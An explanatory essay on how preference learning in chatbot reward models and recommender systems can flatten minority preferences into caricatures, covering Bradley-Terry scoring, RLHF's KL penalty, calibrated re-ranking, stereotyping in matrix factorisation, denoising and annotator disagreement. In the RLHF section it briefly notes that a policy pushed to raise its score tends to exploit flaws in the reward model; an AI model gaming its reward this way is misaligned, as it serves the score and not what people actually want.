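# How treating minority preferences as noise can turn learned user models into caricatures

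## Preference data, user models and what counts as caricature

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that uses people's choices to estimate what they want. For example, a film service estimates which titles a subscriber will watch, and a chatbot's developers estimate which of two answers people would rather read. Both produce a user model, a learned representation of what a person or a population wants, which the system then uses to predict or serve their choices.

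A minority preference is either one held by fewer people than its rival or one that a single person acts on less often. For example, most people comparing two answers to the same question might choose the shorter while some choose the longer, and a subscriber who mostly watches thrillers might occasionally watch a musical. A user model that gives these preferences much less weight than they have in people's actual choices becomes a caricature, meaning that it exaggerates a person's or group's main trait and loses the variation around it.

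### How choices become data

Recommender systems mostly record behaviour, such as clicks, purchases and minutes watched. These records are easy to collect, but a click shows only that someone picked an item from those on the screen. A rating, such as one to five stars, is an explicit judgement of one item by itself. In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two items side by side and picks one.

Chatbot developers use several of these methods. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on chatbot training, Lambert describes paid annotators who converse with a model and choose between two replies, thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in public products, and side-by-side tests on ordinary users. Developers sometimes keep ratings as extra information, but they usually train on comparisons, because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good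 one.

Some information about preferences is lost at this point, before any learning starts. In early work on the Claude models, Anthropic had annotators mark their choice on an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. The scale had no midpoint, so an annotator who liked both answers equally still had to favor one. For training, the developers then reduced the eight points to a single bit, chosen or rejected, which gave weak and strong preferences the same label. "Chosen" means only that the annotator rated an answer above the alternative shown. As Lambert points out, both answers may be right, or both wrong.

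### From comparisons to a score

A recommender usually keeps a separate estimate for each subscriber. The chatbot's counterpart is the reward model (also called a preference model), which developers train on human comparisons to score responses. The standard version takes only the prompt and the response as inputs, not the reader's identity, so each response gets the same score for all readers.

Getting from comparisons to scores takes an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952: the chance of preferring A to B is a logistic function of the difference in their scores. With x for the prompt and r for the score,

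P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))]

Equal scores give each answer an even chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives A about 73 per cent of the choices, and a lead of two points about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the comparisons in the data become as probable as possible. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that only differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score for a prompt would change no prediction. The formula also implies that people who prefer A to B and B to C will mostly prefer A to C. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that human preferences are sometimes circular, with C preferred to A.

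Suppose people repeatedly choose between a short answer and a long one that are equally accurate, and they choose the short one 60 per cent of the time. The Bradley-Terry scores that fit these choices differ by the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41, in favour of the short answer. Putting 0.41 back into the formula gives 60 per cent again, so a pair of scores can preserve the split in the data exactly. A small difference between the scores means that people's preferences are divided.

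The direction of the split is arbitrary, and real data are messier. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the published training recipe for a language model built at Amazon, reports that the chosen answers were longer on average than the rejected ones in each of three public sets of human preferences. The gap was wide in one set (1,055 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, against 624) and slight in another (79 against 73). Longer answers may win because they contain more, which is why the example holds accuracy fixed.

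Once they have a reward model, developers use it to change the chatbot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model in training, or policy, produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. But a reward model is an imperfect guide, and a policy under pressure to raise its score without limit tends to end up exploiting the flaws in the scoring. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the version of the chatbot from just before this stage. Writing π for the policy and π_ref for the reference model, the objective is to find the policy that maximises

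E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

This is expected reward minus beta times the KL penalty. The expectation E averages over prompts x and the responses y that the policy produces. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of giving a response and the reference model's. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. Beta sets how heavily that divergence is penalised. If the reference model gives short and long answers equally often, a policy with 60 per cent short answers incurs a penalty of about 0.02β, and a policy with only short answers about 0.69β. The solution of the objective balances that penalty against the gain in score, which determines how much of the 40 per cent remains.

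### How much current training depends on human comparisons

The recipe above dates from a time when people supplied nearly all the comparisons. In *Lecture 7* of the 2026 course that accompanies his textbook, Lambert says feedback from AI models has become the default. Cost is an obvious reason, since he estimates that a human comparison costs $1 to $10 or more and an AI comparison less than a cent. Yet the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a substantial competitive advantage. Nobody outside those companies knows the mix of human and AI comparisons behind the latest models.

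AI feedback can also carry written principles into training. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares two answers using human-written principles, and its judgments replace human labels. Anthropic has since changed its methods considerably but has kept the written document. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models describes a post-training process aimed at the values in the company's constitution. It also mentions paid workers who help improve the models through "preference selection", among other tasks. Anthropic therefore uses both human comparisons and written principles, but outsiders cannot judge in what proportion.

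Developers can often train models for mathematics and code without preference data, because a program can check the answers. Chang and colleagues train in eight stages, mostly on checkable rewards, and leave RLHF until last because a learned score is the reward most open to exploitation. They collected no new human labels. For the RLHF stage, they used an existing open reward model and about 76,000 prompts from a public preference dataset, but did not use that dataset's human choices in training. Human judgement therefore reaches the chatbot at this stage only through the reward model. They also penalised over-long answers, so they partly decided how long answers should be themselves instead of relying on human comparisons.

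Rubrics fall between checkable answers and bare preferences. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes them as explicit criteria that a language model assesses one by one and combines into a single reward. They extend training to open-ended tasks. Several recent technical reports describe mixtures of rubrics, programmatic checks and learned judges, according to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026).

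Pooled human comparisons now direct less of training than they used to, but they still direct the part where people differ. A developer can check whether a proof is valid without asking people what they prefer, but tone, length and style have no right answer, so the preference must still come from somewhere. Replacing human comparisons with rubrics or AI judges doesn't remove the disagreement. A rubric that rewards brevity imposes one side of the 60/40 split on everyone. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while AI preference data have little noise and more bias. An AI judge that reliably picked the more popular answer would fit this rule, and it would turn the 60/40 split into 100/0 in the data before anyone had trained a reward model.

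### Noise, disagreement and ambivalence

A 60/40 split can arise in at least three ways, and they call for different treatment.

The minority choices in preference data may be mostly noise, meaning variation that reflects no preference, such as slips, inattention or misreading. Suppose everybody prefers short answers, but annotators pick at random in eight comparisons out of ten. Short answers then win the two careful comparisons and, on average, half of the eight random ones, for a total of 60 per cent. The 40 per cent of choices that favour long answers reflect nobody's preference, so a developer who discards them does no harm.

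Disagreement between people produces the same figures if sixty in every hundred always want short answers, forty always want long ones, and nobody makes a mistake. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, distinguish this disagreement from error by the reason behind the label. Carelessness, misunderstood instructions and faulty interfaces are invalid reasons, and better training or design reduces them. Differences that come from an ambiguous task or subjective judgement persist however careful the annotators are.

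Or each of the hundred people may be drawn to both kinds of answer and pick the short one six times in ten. This is ambivalence, which involves neither error nor differences between people. Someone may want a quick reply on Monday and a full explanation on Tuesday. Lambert makes a related point about RLHF theory in *Lecture 8*: the classic argument for representing preferences by a single number requires them to obey certain axioms, but annotators' preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on context and framing.

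Asking everyone the same question twice would separate people with fixed tastes, who would give the same answer both times, from ambivalent people, who would repeat their answer only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Careless annotators would also repeat theirs 52 per cent of the time, so repetition alone cannot distinguish ambivalence from noise. Better working conditions might, because as attention improved, the careless group would move towards choosing short answers 100 per cent of the time, while the ambivalent group would stay at 60 per cent.

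Ordinary preference data allow neither check. Xu and colleagues observe that the major public datasets either have a single annotator or merge several annotators' labels into one. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, which found that most methodology sections gave no figure for agreement between annotators. Modelling choices can hide the ambiguity further. Liu and colleagues describe a common extension of the Bradley-Terry model that multiplies the score difference by a number for each annotator's reliability or expertise. A low number means that the annotator's choices are close to random, so an annotator who is torn between two responses gets the same low number as one who is not reading them.

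### Pooling, sharpening and shrinkage

Even when the data include a real minority preference, three distortions can turn it into a caricature in the user model. Pooling fits one score to choices made by people with different preferences. Sharpening turns a divided preference, such as a 60–40 split, into a much more one-sided output. Shrinkage moves the estimate of a person's preferences towards their group's average because data on that person are scarce. Critics of learned preferences often fail to distinguish these distortions, but each can occur without the others.

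Pooling the hundred people with fixed tastes gives one score for everybody, with the short answer 0.41 ahead. A model is calibrated when the proportions it predicts or produces match those in people's choices, so a chatbot that gives short answers exactly 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated. It still serves individuals badly. The sixty who want short answers get them 60 per cent of the time and the forty who want long answers get them 40 per cent of the time, so only 52 per cent of answers suit the reader. Giving only short answers would raise that to 60 per cent, but the forty would never get the long answers they want. This is awkward for anyone who wants a model to mirror the population, because as long as the chatbot treats all readers alike, ignoring the minority raises average satisfaction. A chatbot that could tell the two kinds of reader apart would suit everyone.

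Sharpening can occur even when users don't disagree. If a reader would choose the long answer four times in ten but gets it one time in twenty, most of a real preference has been lost, even if the model learned only from her choices. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, illustrate the effect with people who prefer apples to oranges by 70 to 30 and a language model that expresses the preference as 90 to 10. They use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the minority option almost never appears.

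Shrinkage pulls the estimate of an individual's preferences towards the group average. Suppose a new user picks the long answer in each of her first three comparisons, and the system gives the group average the weight of ten earlier choices, six short and four long. It then estimates her preference for long answers at 7 out of 13, or 54 per cent, although she has chosen them every time. This may well be prudent, since someone who favoured short answers by 60 to 40 would still pick three long ones in a row about 6 per cent of the time. But if she always wants long answers, the estimate makes her look far more like the group than she is. More choices from her reduce this distortion. After a hundred, all of them long, the same rule puts her at 95 per cent. Collecting more of the same comparisons does not correct the distortion from pooling, because a million more choices from a divided population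 would leave the single score where it was, 0.41 ahead for short answers.

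## How recommender systems lose a person's lesser interests

A recommender usually estimates each subscriber's tastes separately, so it avoids the crudest form of pooling. But its recommendations can still leave out much of what a subscriber likes, even when its estimate of her tastes is exactly right.

### Accuracy as the goal

*Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) explains a problem Steck studied at Netflix, using the example of a subscriber who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films. If the service knows only these proportions, always predicting romance for her next film will be right 70 per cent of the time. Predicting romance 70 per cent of the time and action 30 per cent will be right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The arithmetic is the same as for the chatbot that pleased more readers by giving only short answers, but here the preferences all belong to one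 person, so this is sharpening without pooling, in the terms used above. Developers who choose the most accurate system will choose one that drops action films from her recommendations.

The list can still leave out action films when the service accounts for which films are most popular within each genre. Steck used MovieLens 20M, a public collection of 20 million film ratings, and found that viewers were about 2.1 times as likely to pick the top film in a genre as the tenth. The subscriber is 2.33 times as likely to want a romance as an action film (0.7/0.3), so the tenth romance still outranks the top action film, by a factor of about 1.1. The most accurate list of ten therefore contains no action films. The estimates behind this list are correct, but ranking by them removes her lesser interest. If the service instead filled each place by drawing a genre at random in proportion to her tastes,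 about three places in ten would go to action films, though the list would be somewhat less accurate.

Steck's remedy is to reorder the list after the recommender has scored the films. For each genre g, let p(g) be its share of what the subscriber has watched and q(g) its share of the list. The mismatch between them is

C = Σ p(g) · log[p(g) / q̃(g)], where q̃(g) = 0.99 q(g) + 0.01 p(g)

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence again, now between two sets of genre shares. The small admixture of p keeps it finite when the list lacks a genre. A perfect match scores zero. For this subscriber, eight romances and two action films score about 0.03, while ten romances score 1.13, so the measure penalises leaving an interest out far more than getting its share slightly wrong. The re-ranking algorithm then aims for the list with the highest value of

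(1 − λ) · (total predicted score) − λ · C

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the match matters. Checking every possible list would take too long, so the algorithm builds the list one film at a time, always adding the film that helps most. Steck shows that this shortcut reaches at least 63 per cent of the best possible value of a closely related objective. Kleinberg, Ryu and Tardos (2022), in *Ordered Submodularity and its Applications to Diversifying Recommendations*, point out that his guarantee fails when the top places count for more, as they do if attention fades down the page. They prove a weaker guarantee, of half the best value, for that case.

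On the MovieLens data, with about 140,000 users, moderate re-ranking greatly reduced the mismatch with little loss of recall, the share of each user's held-back films that the list contained. In lists of ten, setting λ to 0.5 cut the average mismatch from 0.677 to 0.274, while recall fell only from 0.209 to 0.199. Setting λ to 0.99 reduced the mismatch to 0.054 but more than halved recall, to 0.090. A high λ reduced recall proportionally less in longer lists. With fifty films and λ again at 0.99, the mismatch fell from 0.185 to 0.009 and recall from 0.464 to 0.417. Some users had been missing more than the averages show. For the tenth of users with the worst-matched lists, documentaries made up about 3 per cent of viewing and almost none of the original fifty recommendations.

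Steck accepts that balancing a list reduces its accuracy. In *Reconciling the Accuracy-Diversity Trade-off in Recommendations*, Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2024) reply that accuracy is a poor measure of the list's value to the subscriber. Accuracy counts how many of the ten films she would like, but she will probably watch only one on a given evening, so a better measure is the chance that the list contains at least one film she likes.

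Their model makes the difference easy to calculate. Suppose she is in the mood for romance on 70 per cent of evenings and for action on the rest. Each film in the right genre appeals to her with probability one half, and films in the other genre do not appeal at all. Ten romances give her 3.5 films she likes on average, but none at all on action evenings, so the list succeeds only about 70 per cent of the time. With six romances and four action films, the average falls to 2.7, but the chance of finding at least one film rises to

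1 − 0.7 × 0.5⁶ − 0.3 × 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.97

This is the best split of ten films because another romance adds almost nothing after the first few, while the first few action films give the person something to watch on evenings when they don't want a romance.

How well this argument holds depends on how many films she watches. In simulations with these numbers, Peng and colleagues found that six romances were still best if she watched two films, but that if she watched five, the best list was all romance. The argument also favours a list more evenly split than her tastes. The proportional list, with seven romances and three action films, would satisfy her on 96 per cent of evenings, slightly fewer than six and four would. As the list grows longer, the best split approaches half and half whatever her tastes. A genre in which she is harder to please needs more places, since each film is less likely to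 suit her. Peng and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why supermarkets give more space to ice cream than to milk, although customers buy milk more often.

There is little evidence on whether viewers prefer calibrated lists. *Calibrated Recommendations*, by Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), surveyed 53 papers that build on Steck's idea or anticipate it, and found that 88 per cent tested it only on historical data. In one study, 32 people rated calibrated recipe suggestions slightly above suggestions chosen for variety, and both well above suggestions chosen for similarity. The survey found only one test on a live service, reported in *Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation*, by Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues (2023). They matched the popularity of the recommended items, not their genre, to each user's history, and the service promoted less popular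 items without losing clicks. This suggests that the loss of accuracy on historical data may overstate the harm to users, but the test did not cover calibration by genre.

Calibration also uses a person's past choices as a guide to what they want now. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach note that old preferences may no longer hold, and that a person who has watched only one genre may get even less variety than before. Steck suggests adding a small share of every genre to the target, which would give the romance and action fan an occasional documentary.

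### One vector per person

Re-ranking can only rearrange films the recommender has already selected, usually its top hundred. If the action films are not among them, changing λ makes no difference. *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems* (Guo, Krauth and colleagues, 2021) shows that a standard way of representing people can prevent two of a person's interests from reaching the top of the list together, whatever she has watched.

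Matrix factorisation gives every user and every item a vector, or list of numbers. It predicts a user's rating of an item from the inner product of their vectors, which is calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. Training adjusts the vectors to fit known ratings. Items that appeal to the same people end up with similar vectors, and items whose audiences dislike each other's choices end up far apart. Guo and colleagues call a set of items jointly accessible if at least one possible user vector would rank exactly those items highest.

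They give an example with four items in two dimensions, labelled here A (2, 4), B (−2, 2), C (−3, −1) and D (3, −3). Each item can come first for some user. But suppose a user likes only A and C. The obvious vector for her is the sum of the two, (−1, 3), which gives scores of 10 for A, 8 for B, 0 for C and −12 for D. The service therefore recommends A and B, although she has no interest in B.

No other user vector solves the problem. A pair's total score is the inner product of the user's vector with the sum of the pair's vectors. The sum for A and C is a weighted average of the sums for three other pairs: 40 per cent A and B, 20 per cent A and D, and 40 per cent B and C. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so for every possible user, at least one of those pairs scores at least as high as A and C. In general, a set is jointly accessible only if its sum lies at a corner of the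 smallest convex shape that contains the sums for all sets of that size. When all item vectors have the same length and the list holds two items, this means the two must be neighbours, with no third item's territory between them.

Guo and colleagues simulated 20,000 users and 500 items on five topics, one of which had little in common with the other four. A fifth of the users liked this minority topic and one majority topic equally. Two-item lists based on these users' true tastes would have drawn about 45 per cent of recommendations from the minority topic, and 30 per cent of the lists would have mixed topics. After training, over 99 per cent of the recommendations to these users came from the minority topic, and no list mixed topics. The model turned these users into caricatures by keeping the taste that set them apart and losing the one they shared with most other people. Guo and colleagues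 think members of cultural minorities are especially vulnerable to this.

The simulated users were designed to have two separate tastes, which real people may not have. The researchers examined the 400 most popular films in a MovieLens dataset of about nine million ratings. The trained model recommended 89 per cent of those films to at least one user, but only 8.1 per cent of the possible pairs were any user's top two. The users' true tastes are unknown, so the low share of pairs may partly reflect what they like. The researchers also found that, for most pairs of films the model recommended separately, they could not construct even an imaginary user who would get both, which is harder to explain by users' tastes.

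The search for imaginary users was approximate, however, and with 64 numbers per vector instead of 32, it found a suitable user for most pairs of simulated items. Yet simulated users' lists did not become more varied, even with 128 numbers. Geometry can therefore rule out some combinations, but training can also fail to find combinations that the geometry allows.

The proposed remedy gives each user several vectors and uses the highest score any of them gives an item. In the four-item example, a user with the vectors (2, 4) and (−3, −1) gives A a score of 20 and C a score of 10, ahead of B at 4 and D at −6. A low score from one vector no longer cancels a high score from another. Guo and colleagues prove that with at least as many vectors as places on the list, any combination of individually accessible items becomes jointly accessible. But the proof shows only that suitable vectors exist.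 For comparison, their experiments used an ideal recommender that already knew each simulated user's two tastes, rather than a multi-vector model that had to learn them from ratings.

### Specialists and generalists

When a recommender crowds out a person's lesser interests, its list is narrower than the person's tastes. Recommenders can also err in the other direction, by giving someone with unusual tastes a list that suits the average user. Ahn and Lin (2023), in *Break Out of a Pigeonhole*, measured both errors in the same 5,180 MovieLens users, using the top twenty recommendations from each of five algorithms they trained.

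Let p again be a user's genre shares in the films she has watched, and q the shares in her recommendations. Write P̄ and Q̄ for the averages of these over all users, and D for a symmetric form of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The stereotype score is

ST = 1 − [average of D(q, Q̄)] / [average of D(p, P̄)]

A score of zero means the recommended profiles differ from their average as much as people's real profiles do, and a score of 0.5 means they differ half as much. Ahn and Lin also calculated each algorithm's miscalibration, the average divergence between a user's own p and q, much as Steck did. They measured ranking accuracy with nDCG, which gives more credit for correct films near the top of the list.

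| Algorithm | How it works | Stereotype score | Miscalibration | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserKNN | Recommends what similar users watched | 0.47 | 2.79 | 0.239 |
| ItemKNN | Recommends films similar to those watched | 0.22 | 3.87 | 0.275 |
| BPR | Learns to rank watched films above others | 0.16 | 4.69 | 0.260 |
| WRMF | Weighted matrix factorisation | 0.07 | 4.79 | 0.325 |
| NeuMF | Neural version of matrix factorisation | 0.12 | 4.42 | 0.289 |

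UserKNN, the simplest of the five, removed almost half of the differences between people, yet its lists came closest to individual users' genre shares. Both can be true because the stereotype score measures only how much people's lists differ, not whether each person gets the right one. If a service recommended science fiction to a horror fan and horror to a science fiction fan, its lists would differ as much as the two users do but match neither. Averaged lists may also have an advantage on miscalibration because they tend to include a little of every genre, and the divergence is largest when a genre is missing.

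A developer who looked only at ranking accuracy would pick WRMF, which stereotyped least but had the worst miscalibration. This fits Steck's argument that the most accurate list is not necessarily the best balanced.

The averages also combine people who lose different things. Ahn and Lin sorted WRMF's users by how far their tastes lay from the typical profile. The atypical users were mostly specialists who watched a few genres intensively, while typical users watched many. Recommendations pulled the specialists towards the average, giving them more varied lists than their viewing warranted, but gave typical users less varied lists, so some of their lesser interests shrank or disappeared. Average miscalibration was about the same for both kinds of user, so it would not have revealed this difference. In a statistical model of all five algorithms, atypical tastes were also associated with stronger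 stereotyping. Across the algorithms, women and older users had higher miscalibration on average than men and younger users. Older users' lists were also more stereotyped under every algorithm, but the gender difference in stereotyping varied between algorithms.

One remedy is to give under-represented users more weight in training. Ahn and Lin tried this by adding extra copies of interactions from the people whose profiles the algorithms had flattened. For each of the five algorithms, either stereotyping fell and miscalibration rose, or the reverse. NeuMF's stereotype score fell from 0.12 to 0.06, but its miscalibration rose from 4.42 to 5.37 and its ranking accuracy dropped. An algorithm can therefore pull people less towards the average without giving them lists closer to their own tastes.

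### Clicks that look like mistakes

Some lesser interests may disappear before the recommender has learned from them. A click shows only that someone picked an item. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024), a review of the field, gives the example of a shopper who opens a product page out of curiosity, with no intention of buying. Developers have good reason to remove such clicks, a process called denoising. The review divides denoising methods into those that select which interactions to keep and those that give suspicious ones less weight.

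*Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation* (2020) defines a noisy interaction as one in which the user clicked but was not satisfied. The data doesn't record satisfaction, so the method has to infer it from something else. According to *Double Correction Framework for Denoising Recommendation* (2024), an influential approach relies on the observation that noisy interactions have higher loss in training than clean ones. Loss is usually minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, so less probable interactions have higher loss. Truncating the loss means ignoring the interactions with the highest loss, and re-weighting means counting them for less.

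Steck's example illustrates the danger to a minority preference. Suppose a simple model predicts romance with probability 0.7 and action with probability 0.3. Each romance then has a loss of 0.36 and each action film a loss of 1.20, although the subscriber enjoyed them all. If the developers discard the tenth of her history with the highest loss, they remove ten action films and no romances. Her recorded preference for action falls from 30 per cent to 22 per cent (20 out of 90). Retraining on the remaining films would raise the loss on action films further, and a second round of discarding would remove nine more.

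Real systems predict individual films from many users' behaviour, so a lesser interest does not necessarily have high loss. If many romance fans also watch action, the model will predict the combination. The films most at risk are those that few similar people watch, and matrix factorisation also has the most trouble with these. High loss means only that a choice is unusual given what the model has learned, which can be true of a mistake or a rare taste.

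Other signs of noise may have the same problem. *Double Correction Framework for Denoising Recommendation* describes a method that uses disagreement between models, because their predictions diverge more on noisy interactions than on clean ones. They might well diverge on a rare taste too. *Personalized Denoising Implicit Feedback for Robust Recommender System* (2025) describes the ideal as the model that noise-free data would have produced. That is a reasonable target, but a developer who cannot observe satisfaction cannot directly tell whether removing a particular click moves the model towards it.

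Average accuracy can rise when a real interest disappears, as Steck's example shows, so accuracy gains from denoising don't show how many real interests it removes. *When Recommendation Denoising Meets Popularity Bias* (2026) examines a closely related problem, how denoising interacts with recommenders' tendency to favour popular items. It formally defines noise as interactions that don't reflect a true preference, and names accidental clicks and an item's position on the screen as typical causes. Clicks that reflect a rare taste are not noise under this definition, but a rule for detecting noise could still remove them. Asking people about the clicks that the rule removes would test this directly.

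Explicit ratings could help, because someone who gives a musical five stars clearly did not click on it by mistake. *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation* avoids such extra data by design. It also corrects only false positives, where someone clicked without being satisfied, and does not address items that a person would have liked but never clicked, so the correction can remove evidence of an interest but never add any.

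### Recommendations that change later choices

Recommendations also affect what the subscriber watches next, and the service then learns from that. Yeung (2018), in *Do recommender systems benefit users?*, simulated users who sometimes chose products by taste and otherwise bought whatever the system recommended. When they relied heavily on the system, its recommendations could become no better than random draws. The system still scored high on the standard accuracy test, because the test data consisted largely of purchases it had prompted.

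Yeung also simulated people with two tastes. Even though these people chose products for themselves 95 per cent of the time, their recommendations under-represented the lesser taste, more so for people with more products in their collections. In the single-taste simulations and in tests based on MovieLens data, it helped to give products that users had chosen for themselves twice the weight of products the recommender had suggested. With this change, an action film that Steck's subscriber searched for would count for more than a romance the service had recommended to her.

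Yeung's users kept the same tastes throughout. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) ask what happens if exposure changes people's tastes. They represent a person's interest in an item as a number that can rise or fall each time the service shows the item. Interest is weakly degenerate if, over unlimited time, it keeps reaching values further from where it began, even if it sometimes returns, and strongly degenerate if it moves away and eventually stops returning.

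Whether this happens depends on how people respond to repetition. In the simplest version of the model, interest after each showing is

μ_next = (1 + k) · μ + b

Suppose k is 0.1 and b is −0.1, so an interest of 1 does not change. After ten showings, someone who starts at 2 reaches about 3.6, someone who starts at 0 falls to about −1.6, and the gap between them keeps growing. If both signs are reversed, the first person falls to about 1.35 after ten showings, the second rises to about 0.65, and both approach 1. Interest settles if k is between −2 and 0, as it might be when people tire of what they see often, and moves toward extremes if k is positive.

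With chance added, weak degeneracy only needs, roughly, a level of interest above which a further rise is always possible and below which a further fall is always possible. Strong degeneracy also requires that steps be limited in size and that the average push outwards at the extremes never fade. These results apply to an item that the service keeps showing forever. They don't establish how long the process takes or whether a particular person's interests behave this way.

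Jiang and colleagues simulated the harmful case with 100 items, five recommendations at a time and 5,000 rounds. A click raised interest in an item, and ignoring it lowered interest. Every system except one that chose at random soon narrowed its recommendations to the five items that clicks reinforced most. A system with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests drove those interests to extremes faster than two learning algorithms that still had to explore, so better prediction made the problem worse. In this simulation, interest changed only for items on display. A lesser interest that dropped off the list therefore stayed intact, but the person could not act on it and the service got no new evidence of it.

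If the set of items stays the same, random exploration slows this degeneration but does not stop it. Adding new items does more, because the service can then limit how often anyone sees the same one. Random selection and one of the learning algorithms stopped degenerating even when the supply of new items grew more and more slowly, while the other learning algorithm needed steady growth. The two systems with perfect knowledge of the user kept degenerating at every growth rate tested, so a larger catalogue helps only if the service shows people the new items.

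The field studies that Jiang and colleagues review, from 2014 to 2018, found mixed evidence on whether narrowing occurs in practice. Nguyen and colleagues found that the films people were offered on MovieLens and the films they watched both became less diverse over time. Flaxman and colleagues associated reading news through online services with greater political polarisation, but also with more exposure to the side that readers liked less. Three other studies found evidence against filter bubbles in online news. Bakshy and colleagues concluded that people's own choices limited what they saw on Facebook more than the ranking algorithm did. Most of this evidence concerns politics, where people may behave differently than they do with films, and it predates current recommenders.

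*CLEAR* (2026) describes a more recent randomised experiment on Instagram, in a system that recommends videos to match interests described in words. The developers compared their previous fixed policy with one that varied which of a user's interests supplied topics. Under the new policy, the number of active interests for which people watched a matching video for at least three seconds was 8.34 per cent higher. How a service selects topics can therefore affect how many of their interests people get to act on. However, three seconds is a low threshold, and the experiment did not compare people's interests before and after long use. To show that recommendations narrow those interests, researchers would need to follow people over time and randomly assign some of them to a service with less repetition.

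## Whether disagreement between annotators is noise

Chatbot developers who discard surprising labels may discard real preferences, just as a recommender that discards surprising clicks may discard a real taste. The developers usually have less information to judge by, because many preference datasets hold a single choice for each pair of answers and no record of who made it, while a film service has each subscriber's viewing history.

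### What one label per person can establish

Annotators can split 60/40 in favour of short answers because they belong to firm camps, because they are all ambivalent, or because they share a preference but choose partly at random. Let p be one person's probability of choosing the short answer. In firm camps, p is 1 for some people and 0 for the rest, while in the other two cases it is 0.6 for everyone. One label per person can only be used to estimate the average of p, which is 0.6 in all three cases. Any mixture of the three with the same average fits the labels equally well.

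Adding annotators who each label the pair only once does not help show whether disagreement comes from camps, ambivalence or noise. In all three cases, three people picked at random will all choose the short answer 21.6 per cent of the time, split two to one for it 43.2 per cent, split two to one against it 28.8 per cent, and all choose the long answer 6.4 per cent.

A second label from the same person does help. Averaged over the population, the chance that someone repeats her choice is

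1 − 2m(1 − m) + 2V

where m is the average of p and V is its variance between people. With m at 0.6 this is 0.52 + 2V, which ranges from 52 per cent when p is the same for everyone to 100 per cent for firm camps, where V is 0.24. If 76 per cent of people repeated their choice, V would be 0.12, which is what a population half firm and half ambivalent would produce. The calculation assumes that people have forgotten their first answer, since someone who remembers it may repeat it just to be consistent.

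Knowing which annotator gave each label can partly replace having annotators label the same pair again. An annotator who prefers long answers will choose the long answer again on a second, unrelated pair, while an ambivalent or careless annotator will do so 40 per cent of the time. This works only if length matters to the annotator in the same way for both questions.

Neither method separates ambivalence from noise. Comparisons in which one answer is obviously better would, because annotators who pick at random eight times in ten would get only 60 per cent of them right, while ambivalent annotators would get nearly all of them right.

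### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), is the most detailed study of disagreement in preference data. The researchers obtained the individual labels behind two datasets previously released only in aggregated form. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and said whether their favourite was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer in about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. They called a pair diverging if annotators favoured different answers and at least one had a significant preference. In MultiPref, 39 per cent of pairs diverged, compared with 24 per cent in HelpSteer2.

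A disagreement rate of 39 per cent does not by itself rule out noise. If four annotators shared every preference but each made a mistake in one comparison out of ten, at least one would dissent on 34 per cent of pairs. To find out why people disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of them then used the list to label 50 more pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent.

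| Cause | What annotators could differ over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or plain paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | Which of several readings of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style in poems and other creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
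| Safety | Whether a request is acceptable | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should attempt the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer or decline | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | Which way of declining is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | How much a false or broken answer matters, if anyone notices | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste, not mistakes. But they inferred the causes from the answers without asking the annotators, and almost any two answers differ in length or layout. If an annotator had chosen at random between a long answer and a short one, a reader looking for a reason would probably have attributed the disagreement to verbosity. The table therefore shows that reasonable people could have disagreed about these pairs, but not how often the dissenting annotator actually had a reason.

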